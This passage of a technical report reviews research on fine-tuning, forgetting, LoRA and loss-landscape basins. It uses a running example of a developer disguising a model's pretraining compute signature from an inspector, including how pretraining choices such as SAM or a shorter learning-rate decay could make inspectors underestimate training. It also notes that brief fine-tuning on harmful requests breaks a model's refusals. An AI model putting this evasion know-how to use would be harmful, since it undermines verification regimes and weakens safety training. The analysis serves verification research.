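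As a comparison with random noise, they took a random matrix and added a second one multiplied by 0.1. This moves the weights by 10% of their original norm. But the variances of independent random numbers add, so the variance of the entries rises only from 1 to 1.01. The singular values therefore grow by only about 0.5%. This helps explain how an update spread thinly over many unrelated directions can be large and still barely change the singular values.

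This agrees with what Borodin and colleagues found in OLMo 2, and extends it to a Llama model and a different optimiser, LionW. It also makes the developer's problem worse, because the fine-tuning that removed a third of the model's margin on unrelated benchmarks barely changed the spectrum shown.

LoRA and full fine-tuning change a matrix's strongest singular vectors differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had released, along with RoBERTa-base, a small older language model. They compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the original matrix. After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong vector had a close match of similar strength. After LoRA, some had no close match. They call a vector an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity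 with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. They found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, where LoRA is close to full fine-tuning, the model fine-tuned on mathematics had none.

Intruder dimensions seem to cause some of the forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced only the singular value of the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics instructions at rank 256, shrinking these values to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. When they instead reduced the singular value of an original singular vector of similar strength, forgetting rose. The experiment is persuasive because it changes one thing and has a close control, although the largest effects come from selected examples.

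### A forgetting law for LoRA

Kalajdzievski tried to predict forgetting from the settings of the fine-tuning run. The experiments used the Llama 2 chat model and LoRA at six ranks from 8 to 256, and trained on either instruction data or 100 news articles published in September 2023, after Meta had released the model. Forgetting was the variant loss described earlier, measured on Wikipedia text. It followed a straight line:

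forgetting ≈ s − c × (loss on the fine-tuning data).

For the instruction data, c was about 1.73 and s about 2.05, so forgetting rose by about 0.17 when the loss on the new data fell by 0.1. For the news articles, c was about 1.06 and s about 3.13, so forgetting rose by about 0.11 for the same fall in loss. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variation for the instruction data and 97.4% for the news articles, almost regardless of rank.

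The loss on the new data in turn depended on the number of weights trained, P, and the number of updates, N:

loss ≈ k × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ + m.

The bracket shrinks as P or N grows, so the loss falls towards m. Forgetting rises as the loss falls, quickly at first and then more slowly towards a ceiling. Kalajdzievski calls this a shifted power law. The fitted exponents were similar for the two datasets, with α near 0.04 and β between 0.10 and 0.15.

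Kalajdzievski concludes that a developer cannot avoid forgetting by stopping early or training fewer weights, because both reduce forgetting only by reducing learning. Within LoRA, Biderman and colleagues' mathematics results agree with this. Their code instruction results fit less well, because full fine-tuning forgot far more than LoRA for the same amount of learning. When Kalajdzievski checked other fine-tuning methods, the straight line tended to underestimate forgetting.

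The law comes from short runs. The longest used 260 updates of 32 passages with at most 512 tokens each, or about 4.3 million tokens. That is nearly 5,000 times fewer than in Biderman and colleagues' raw-text runs, so applying the law to billions of tokens would be a guess. It also leaves out replay, which mixes some of the original pretraining data into the fine-tuning data to limit forgetting. The law relates forgetting to how well a model fits new text, and nobody has shown that the same line would hold for a developer whose goal is to shift a signature.

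Kalajdzievski also found that the chat model refused fewer harmful requests after LoRA training, a loss that ability benchmarks would miss. The original model refused 32 of 50, and after training at rank 8 on the instruction data it refused 16. A developer who altered a finished model to hide its compute might have to repeat some of its safety training, which would change the weights again.

### When LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning

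Later comparisons suggest that LoRA's advantage comes less from the method itself than from how researchers set up the runs. The learning rate matters most. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, a 2026 survey by He, Ye and colleagues with more than 3,000 experiments, found that LoRA and its variants were more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. The survey measured performance on the new task rather than forgetting, but the learning rate affects both.

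*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) challenges the 2024 comparison, in which Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate that made each method learn best. The later study could reproduce their result by doing the same. But at a lower learning rate, full fine-tuning, like LoRA, learned less and forgot less, and in the study's experiments some fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned with the optimiser used in its pretraining, and it may not carry over to large models. However, the objection to how the 2024 study chose learning rates applies whatever the model's size, and it would particularly affect the code instruction runs, where full fine-tuning looked worst.

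Two other studies found little difference in forgetting between the methods. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on new knowledge until LoRA and full fine-tuning had taught it about the same number of answers. Across four sets of questions, the model then lost 703 previously correct answers under full fine-tuning and 705 under LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also reports comparable forgetting after training models to translate with each method. It attributes this to the base models already translating well, so that the new task required a smaller shift than code or mathematics had.

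The optimiser also affects how much a model learns and forgets. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compares Muon, a newer optimiser, with Adam, the type used to pretrain the models it tests. When Llama-2-7B was fully fine-tuned on mathematics, it forgot more and learned less with Muon than with Adam. A poorly matched optimiser can therefore worsen both, so more forgetting does not always come with more learning. LoRA reduced the forgetting with Muon. A developer disguising its own model would know which optimiser it had used in pretraining, so it could avoid this mismatch.

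LoRA can also forget more than full fine-tuning, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found in RoBERTa when they raised LoRA's learning rate. The models with the most intruder dimensions forgot the most but were no more accurate on the new task. When they kept the scaling factor on LoRA's update at 8 instead of raising it with the rank, models reached the same accuracy on the new task but forgot more. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with other methods that train few parameters. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of twelve settings, but it forgot the most in a setting with small adapters on a Qwen model, because of a run with a high learning rate.

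Results are less consistent when a model learns several tasks in succession. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and intruder dimensions accumulated with each task. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, where full fine-tuning lost 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks and LoRA lost only 0.6. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%), evidently because it had learned more in the first place. Both experiments used small classifiers, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Still, merging repeated updates into the weights, as in the RoBERTa experiment, is closer to what a developer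 would do if it had to correct a disguise more than once, and LoRA forgot faster than full fine-tuning there.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that adding a regulariser, a term in the training objective that discourages certain changes, reduced forgetting and improved accuracy on the new task compared with plain LoRA. The figures above are therefore estimates of forgetting under common methods, and a determined developer might be able to reduce it further.

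### How much LoRA can learn

If LoRA forgets less largely because it learns less, it matters when it learns less. The clearest evidence is *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each. On instruction and reasoning datasets of the size developers usually use after pretraining, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curves. Lower ranks followed the same curve up to a point and then fell behind, which suggests that the adapter had reached its capacity.

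A rough calculation shows where that point might lie. Research cited by Thinking Machines suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and language models usually have a loss of about 1 bit per token. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-256 adapter on every layer has about 0.7 billion parameters, so it could store about 1.4 billion bits, or about 1.4 billion tokens. At rank 16 the figure is about 90 million tokens. Learning general patterns takes less capacity than memorising text, so adapters can probably learn usefully from more tokens than these estimates suggest.

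Even so, they fit the 2024 results well. Biderman and colleagues' raw-text datasets of 20 billion tokens were about fourteen times too large for rank 256, and LoRA never caught up with full fine-tuning on them. Their instruction datasets, at 73 and 103 million tokens, were well within rank 256's capacity, and rank 256 matched or nearly matched full fine-tuning. Rank 16 was at about its limit on the instruction data and lagged behind.

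Thinking Machines also found that LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues used the same rate for both methods in their Python code runs, so a higher rate might have made LoRA learn more there, and perhaps forget more as well. In reinforcement learning, where the model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Thinking Machines explains that the reward for each attempt provides only about 1 bit of information. An experiment with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters.

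Thinking Machines found that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, but it measured only learning, not how much either model forgot. When the two methods learn equally well, LoRA can't be forgetting less because it learned less. More recent comparisons at equal learning have produced conflicting results on whether LoRA forgets less at all.

### The price of moving the weights

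LoRA's low forgetting and full fine-tuning's large weight changes come from different runs, so an estimate of how much capability a developer would lose by disguising its pretraining compute should not combine them. On Python code, rank-16 LoRA lowered the retained score by about 0.01 and raised the HumanEval score by about 0.02, while full fine-tuning lowered the retained score by 0.10 and raised the HumanEval score by 0.12.

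LoRA's low rank also limits which signatures it can change. A standard result on the singular values of sums of matrices implies that a rank-r update can change the number of singular values above any given level by at most r. In a matrix 4,096 wide, a rank-16 update can change that number by at most 16 out of 4,096. It can hardly change the overall shape of the spectrum, however large its entries are, but it could still affect the few outliers that Borodin and colleagues found in models with longer pretraining.

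Ordinary LoRA would probably add to those outliers, though, because it creates intruder dimensions, which are new directions with large singular values. A developer claiming 10 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 20 trillion would want fewer outliers, since Borodin and colleagues' models had more of them after more pretraining. Nobody has tested whether an inspector would mistake intruder dimensions for signs of longer pretraining, and the two may look quite different in detail.

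Full fine-tuning doesn't limit the rank of the weight change as LoRA does, but it barely changed the singular values in Biderman and colleagues' code runs or in OLMo 2. By Mirsky's inequality, shifting the singular values requires a weight change of at least the same size. In these studies, a change of that size could be harmless or very damaging, depending on the data and the learning rate.

None of these studies measured a compute signature. Biderman et al. and Shuttleworth et al. compared each fine-tuned model only with its own base model, not with a model of the same design that had less pretraining. Their results therefore give the ability lost per token of fine-tuning or per point gained on a new skill. The developer in the running example would need to know the ability lost per unit of displacement, which requires measuring both in the same run.

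Llama-2-7B had somewhat more pretraining tokens per parameter than the running example's 200, so the two are comparable. But Biderman and colleagues tested it at only one pretraining length, so we cannot tell from their tables whether the same fine-tuning would damage a model more if it had been pretrained for twice as long.

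## Why longer pretraining makes weights costlier to change

Several groups have applied the same fine-tuning or the same random noise to models that differ in how long they were pretrained. The models with more pretraining usually lost more capability. This would mean that the more pretraining a developer has to hide, the more capability the model loses when the developer hides it. The evidence for this effect is good in small models but limited in large ones, and a developer who expects to hide its compute can weaken the effect by pretraining differently.

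### One model at several stages of pretraining

Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on two instruction datasets, Anthropic-HH and Tülu, using the learning rate that worked best on the new task for each checkpoint. They then tested how well the models followed instructions, using an automatic score called AlpacaEval, and how they performed on ten standard benchmarks.

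Before fine-tuning, checkpoints with more pretraining always performed better. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on benchmarks such as the ARC science questions. It performed about as well as the checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens, half as much pretraining.

Beyond some number of tokens, further pretraining makes a model worse once someone has modified it, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. In OLMo-1B, this began at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The effect also depended on what they measured. When they taught the model to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on images but lowered its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

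Springer and colleagues point out a confound in the experiment. All the checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate declined steadily, so the 3-trillion-token checkpoint had more pretraining than the 1.5-trillion-token one and was saved when updates were smaller. They also found no catastrophic overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### The noise test

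To remove the confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained the small models described earlier, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, and ended every run with the learning rate at zero. The runs for the 30-million-parameter model, which they report most fully, ranged from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

Their simplest modification was random noise. If θ is the list of pretrained weights, the modified weights are

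θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from a normal distribution N(0, γ²Σ).

Σ is the covariance of the random values the weights had before pretraining, and γ sets the strength of the noise. With γ = 0.02, for example, the random change to each weight is typically 2% of that weight's typical size before pretraining. Damage is the change in perplexity on held-out web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

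The damage from noise rose steadily with pretraining length, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Meanwhile the unmodified model's perplexity kept falling, but by less and less. Perplexity after noise is the unmodified model's perplexity plus the damage, so it fell while the model improved faster than the damage grew, then rose once the damage grew faster. With stronger noise, it reached its minimum at a shorter pretraining run.

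Springer and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, Python code, question answering and three text classification tasks. At a fixed learning rate, the rise in perplexity on web text grew steadily with pretraining length, and at high learning rates the U-shape appeared again. However, they do not prove that a fixed learning rate moves every model's weights equally far, so it is only a rough way to make the modification equal across models.

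In practice, a developer would tune the learning rate for each model. When Springer and colleagues did this, long pretraining still harmed web-text perplexity for four of the six datasets and performance on the new task for two of them. A smaller learning rate could reduce the damage, but the model then learned the new task less well. A developer trying to shift a signature would face the same trade-off, because a small learning rate protects the model but may leave the signature where it was.

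### Why late learning is fragile

Springer and colleagues explain progressive sensitivity with a toy network that can be analysed exactly. The network multiplies its input by two square matrices of width d and learns to match a fixed matrix, whose singular values, σ₁ > σ₂ > …, are the features to be learned. Starting from tiny weights, it learns them one at a time, largest first.

Learning feature n removes σₙ² of the network's error. But it also makes the network more exposed to noise, because noise in either of the two matrices is multiplied by whatever strength the other matrix has acquired. If every weight receives noise of variance γ², feature n adds 2dγ²σₙ to the expected error. The net change from learning it is

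(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ,

which is harmful whenever σₙ is below 2dγ². Take d = 100 and γ = 0.05, so that 2dγ² = 0.5. A feature of strength 2 removes 4 units of error and adds 1, a clear gain. A later feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the network would have been better off, after noise, without it.

Changing feature n from σₙ to a new value τₙ during fine-tuning has a cost of (τₙ − σₙ)². Fine-tuning cannot damage features the network never learned, which stay at zero, so each newly learned feature adds to what it can damage. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights delays the point at which more pretraining hurts, but worsens performance on the new task.

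The toy network also suggests that perfectly disguising extra training would undo its benefits. To make the network's spectrum look like that of one with less training, a developer would have to push the most recently learned features back to zero. Removing each feature would raise the error by σₙ², exactly the amount that learning it had removed, so the developer would end up with the less capable network. Real transformers may not behave this way, because the toy analysis assumes that the new task shares the old one's singular vectors, so fine-tuning can change only the singular values. In the OLMo 2 models, continued pretraining changed mainly the singular vectors.

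A second account concerns the shape of the loss around the finished weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in pretraining loss after a small change Δ in the weights as

forgetting ≈ ½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction they move. The formula comes from a second-order expansion of the loss, leaving out the slope because it is close to zero at the end of pretraining. Halving the distance cuts forgetting to a quarter, and moving in a flat direction costs less than moving equally far in a steep one. In 60-million-parameter models that Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on code, κ increased with the number of pretraining tokens, which is progressive sensitivity in another form. The formula usually overestimated the loss they then observed,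 and by more for longer pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

One reason curvature rises is that the learning rate falls during pretraining. In a bowl-shaped valley of curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot settle there. Lowering η raises this limit, which lets training settle in steeper valleys. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the whole phenomenon to this effect of learning-rate decay.

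If longer pretraining is useful because of fragile late features, the extra sensitivity unavoidably comes with the extra capability. If the learning-rate schedule is responsible for the sensitivity, the developer can choose another schedule. Watts and colleagues have some evidence for the second view. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the final decline in learning rate. The shorter the decline, the less the models forgot after fine-tuning on code.

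### Evidence from other groups

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested stability differently. They copied a network, added a small perturbation to one copy, and trained both copies on the same data in the same order. Then they measured how far the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. A large rise, called a high barrier, means that the perturbation led the two copies to different solutions.

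Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in image classifiers but sometimes less stable in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of MultiBERT, a version of BERT with public checkpoints, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five tasks, the copies from the last checkpoint had the highest barriers between them. Fine-tuning OLMo checkpoints on school mathematics also became less stable with longer pretraining. These results only partly support Springer and colleagues, because a barrier between two copies is not a loss of ability, and because MultiBERT went through its training data about 100 times, which large language models do not do.

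Kwok and colleagues also found little or no relation in the fine-tuned language models between the distance separating the two copies' weights and the height of the barrier, just as distance alone was a poor guide to forgetting.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) reports that OLMo checkpoints from late in pretraining learned new knowledge less well and forgot more than earlier ones, at both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Checkpoints from the middle of the run performed best overall. Springer and colleagues found no such decline with longer pretraining at 7 billion parameters, but they fine-tuned on instructions, whereas the 2024 experiments taught new facts. Their result also does not rule out that the 7-billion-parameter model kept becoming more sensitive, because sensitivity can grow with pretraining without cancelling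 its benefit.

Sensitivity may not rise smoothly, either. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ at one checkpoint barely changed the loss, but after 200 more training steps the perturbed model gave a different top prediction for 35.7% of tokens. The sensitive checkpoints fell in particular windows of the run. Like the work of Kwok and colleagues, this tests later training, and its perturbations are far smaller than the changes a disguise would need.

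### Preparing the model during pretraining

A developer that plans to disguise a model, or thinks it might have to, can make the weights easier to change before disguising it. The recipes in the experiments above were designed to produce the best possible base model, but Watts and colleagues asked what happens when a recipe is designed to produce a model that survives later changes.

Their main method is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights, rather than just the loss at those weights. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This takes two passes instead of the usual one, so it roughly doubles the compute.

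Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, in over 80 runs, and then ran more than 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. They compared runs that had learned the new task equally well, which avoids the problem in some of the LoRA comparisons. They measured forgetting by how much the pretraining loss rose during fine-tuning. When 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens were fine-tuned on code, the loss rose by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1, or 80% less, after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

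SAM models forgot less than ordinary models even when Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, so their lower sensitivity can't be only because SAM trains more slowly. On three of the five datasets, ordinary models became more fragile once their loss had fallen far enough, while SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested. This is the best evidence that being well trained doesn't inevitably make a model sensitive, although it comes from very small models.

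Using SAM throughout a large pretraining run would take a great deal of extra compute, so the researchers also tried using it only in the last 10% of the run, while the learning rate declined. This adds about 10% to the compute and keeps much of the benefit. They then tested a version that adds even less compute on a larger model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, after it had finished its 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. They trained two copies for another 50 billion tokens, one with SAM and one with the standard optimiser, and then fine-tuned both.

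| Measurement | Standard optimiser | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average benchmark score before fine-tuning | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| Forgetting after mathematics problems (MetaMath) | baseline | 31% less |
| Forgetting after mathematics questions and answers (StackMathQA) | baseline | 22% less |
| Forgetting after mixed instructions (Tülu 3) | baseline | 35% less |
| Benchmark loss from rounding weights to 4 bits | baseline | 40% less |

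Base quality fell by 0.3 points. SAM reduced forgetting after some kinds of fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning on texts about music. The 50 billion tokens are 1.25% of the original run, so SAM's second pass added about 1.25% to the compute. In the same proportion, it would add about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to the running example. Watts and colleagues started from a finished model, so a developer could also take this step late, after deciding to understate its compute.

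In the small models, two simpler changes also reduced forgetting: raising the peak learning rate, even to ten times the value that gave the best base model, and shortening the learning rate's final decline. Both eventually worsened the base model. The best base model came from a decline lasting 20% of the run, and the least forgetting came from one lasting 5%, the shortest tested. A developer who pushed either change that far would accept a worse base model in exchange for a smaller loss of quality later.

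In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at 140. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks. Across these models, weight decay above the usual 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning.

At 20 tokens per parameter, stronger decay also improved the base model, but at 140 it raised the pretraining loss from 2.6088 with decay at 0.1 to 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. On average, the model trained at 0.3 gave the correct next token about 1.2% less probability than the one trained at 0.1, and the model trained at 1.0 gave it about 9% less. Both did noticeably better than the 0.1 model after fine-tuning, and 0.3 was the best setting for reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues caution that for very large or heavily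 overtrained models, lower pretraining loss may matter more than adaptability.

Han and colleagues measured how well models learned new tasks, but not how much they forgot. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between a model's loss on its training data and on fresh text, which means it retained less of the specific text it had read. Their results therefore show that a developer can make a model more adaptable, but give little evidence about whether its earlier abilities would survive a disguising fine-tune.

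In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models pretrained with Muon degraded more in the same noise test than models pretrained with AdamW, and the gap grew with the amount of pretraining. Muon models started with a lower loss, but after noise was added they kept that advantage only if pretraining was short. A developer who expected to alter its model later would have a reason to prefer AdamW.

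Developers can reduce the harm from overtraining even after pretraining ends. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) did so with the OLMo-1B checkpoints in two ways, by switching to instruction data gradually instead of suddenly and by using replay throughout. So the damage depends partly on the path the weights take during fine-tuning, which the developer controls.

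Preparation can also change what an inspector measures. Watts and colleagues found that, in small models trained in the ordinary way, the damage from rounding weights to 4 bits increased sharply with pretraining length. This is direct evidence for a signature whose evidence had so far come from the noise test. But SAM cut that damage by a factor of two to three in the longest runs. An inspector whose comparison models had ordinary training would probably underestimate how long a SAM model had trained, and the developer would have shifted the signature without fine-tuning the model to disguise it. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that raising weight decay to 1.0 roughly halved the effective rank of the product of the query and key matrices in attention.

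### Applying this to a 100-billion-parameter model

In the running example, the developer declares 100 tokens per parameter for a model that had 200. Progressive sensitivity implies that the same change in the weights would damage this model more than it would damage one that really had 100. By the curvature formula, if κ were 20% higher after 20 trillion tokens than after 10 trillion, the same change would cause 20% more forgetting. The 20% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured κ for a model of this size after either amount of pretraining.

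A longer-trained model's weights would also have to move further. To pass for a model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, a model trained on 200 needs a larger change in its weights than one trained on 110, and forgetting grows with the square of that distance. If the fine-tuning hides a lot of pretraining, the distance could easily matter more than the increase in sensitivity.

Higher sensitivity does not mean that the longer-trained model ends up worse. In OLMo-1B, more pretraining began to make the fine-tuned model worse at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the example's 200. In the 30-million-parameter models, 200 is near the low end of the range tested, where the base model was still improving faster than its sensitivity grew unless the modification was strong. The 7-billion-parameter model showed no such reversal, but it was tested only up to about 430 tokens per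 parameter.

It isn't clear that tokens per parameter is the right way to compare models, however. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, give the only published rule for how the onset of a related problem moves with size. They trained eight models with 5 to 314 million parameters on a repeating sequence of eight languages, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each cycle they let a copy of the model learn Vietnamese, which was not in the sequence, and recorded how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower at learning, and larger models held out longer. The onset followed

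T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827,

where P is the number of parameters and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For one billion parameters this gives 1.8 trillion tokens, not far from the 2.5 trillion that Springer and colleagues found. Three of the small models also slowed down when they read all eight languages mixed together, so the changes of language did not cause the problem by themselves.

Three simple rules agree roughly at one billion parameters and disagree widely at 100 billion:

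| Rule for the onset | 7 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens, 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| Power law from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | 9 trillion | about 80 trillion |
| Fixed ratio, 2,500 tokens per parameter | 17.5 trillion | 250 trillion |

The example's 20 trillion tokens are far past the onset under the first rule but well short of it under the other two. The 7-billion null result is only weak evidence against the first rule, because its 3 trillion tokens are barely past that rule's onset of 2.5 trillion. The power law must be extrapolated from 314 million parameters to 100 billion, a factor of more than 300, and it describes how fast models learn, whereas a developer disguising a model cares about what it forgets. Saved checkpoints from a run like that of Llama-3-8B, which reached 15 trillion tokens, could help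 show which of the last two rules is more accurate, since they predict onsets of about 10 trillion and 20 trillion tokens at that size.

Even an accurate rule for the onset would describe only ordinary fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the directions in which models move when they learn code, and the noise test averages over all directions. Fine-tuning to target a signature would move the weights in directions that neither experiment measured separately, where the loss could be steeper or flatter.

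## When weights can change without loss of ability

The argument that hiding a model's pretraining is self-defeating assumes that forgetting limits how far a developer can move the model's weights. There is no such limit in general, because some very large changes leave a model's behaviour exactly the same, while some tiny ones ruin it. Experiments can only bound the loss of ability from particular kinds of training, and a small amount of replay greatly reduces that loss.

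### Three distances

Weight distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the weights. Output distance measures how differently two models predict the same text. Displacement is how far a signature moves. A developer who disguises a model needs displacement, because the inspector reads the signature, but wants to keep output distance small, because users care about what the model produces. Weight distance matters only through its effect on the other two.

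One example is a very small network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by its output weight. The network then adds the two results. With input weights 2 and 1 and output weights 3 and 5, an input of 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. Treated as a vector, the four weights have a length of 6.24.

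| Change to the network | Weight distance | Output for an input of 1 | Norm of the input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 2.24 |
| Swap the two units | 3.16 | 11 | 2.24 |
| Multiply the first unit's input weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 | 18.2 | 11 | 20.0 |
| Raise the first unit's output weight from 3 to 4 | 1 | 13 | 2.24 |

Only the smallest change in the table alters the network's output. Swapping the units moves the weights by half their length, and rescaling moves them by almost three times their length, but neither changes the output for any input. Rescaling by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10 would also leave the output the same, so the weights can move any distance without changing the output.

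Rescaling also changes the norm of the input weights, so the norm of a single layer isn't strong evidence when the developer has a motive to change it. An inspector can instead measure something that rescaling doesn't change, such as each unit's input weight times its output weight, which is 6 for the first unit both before and after. Thakur and Khoury's ancestry score multiplies the two matrices in this way.

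Some weight changes in large transformers also leave the outputs the same. Thakur and Khoury used one when they shuffled feed-forward units. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, note another, which is rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together. Ordinary training tends not to make these changes, because it follows the slope of the loss, which is zero along any direction in which the outputs stay the same. Any limit on how much weights can change without loss of ability therefore has to specify the directions and the training method it applies to.

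### How wide the harmless region is

Chen, Wei and colleagues measured how much random change a large model can tolerate. They added a separate random number, multiplied by a scale α, to each weight in the chat versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They raised α step by step, and at each step they tested the models' general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

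The scores formed a "basin", flat in the middle with steep sides. For Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics stayed at 0.84 and general knowledge at 0.76 until α passed 0.0015. Coding fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at α = 0.004 and reached zero at 0.006. A random change of scale α moves d weights by a distance of about α√d. The basin's size was taken to be α = 0.003, which is a distance of about 251 for 7 billion weights. At that distance, the coding score had fallen to 0.80.

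They compared that radius with the distances between released or fine-tuned models:

| Starting model | Other model | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned briefly on harmful requests | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on general instructions (Alpaca) | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own base model | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its version for very long texts | 152 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek's further-trained version | 359 |
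| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the basin, but DeepSeek's version, at 359, does not fit this. The last row matters more for disguising a model's pretraining, because the two useful models in it are seven times the radius apart. Random changes become harmful at the edge of the basin, but capable models exist far beyond it.

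Distance is just as poor a guide to loss of ability when the weights move only a little. A search for the most damaging direction found one along which even a very short move destroyed every ability. Moving the weights in the direction of a brief fine-tune on harmful requests had an intermediate effect. It quickly broke the model's refusals but left its general knowledge, mathematics and coding intact.

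The paper also contains a proof, and it is easy to misread as the missing limit. Suppose copies of a model with random noise of scale σ in their weights score q on average, where a perfect score is 1. Then noisy copies of any other model at distance d score at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With q = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 guarantees a score of at least 0.61, and a move of 0.01 guarantees only 0.02. The proof therefore covers distances about 25,000 times smaller than the basin's radius, and every fine-tune in the table went further. It also bounds the wrong thing for the self-defeating argument. It shows that very small moves must be safe, which doesn't imply that larger ones must do harm.

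Random changes to the weights are also a poor guide to the effects of training. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that noise sets an upper limit on the damage from well-intentioned fine-tuning, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model. Their measurements on a 127-million-parameter model seem to contradict this when noise and fine-tuning move the weights equally far. If the units in their table are correct, noise that moved the weights by about 56 raised the loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.07, while fine-tuning on code that moved them by about 0.56 raised it to 3.59. Mapping a basin with noise may therefore greatly overstate how far a developer could safely move a model by training it.

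Larger models have wider basins. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model barely has one, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. This would favour the developer in the running example, whose model has 100 billion parameters.

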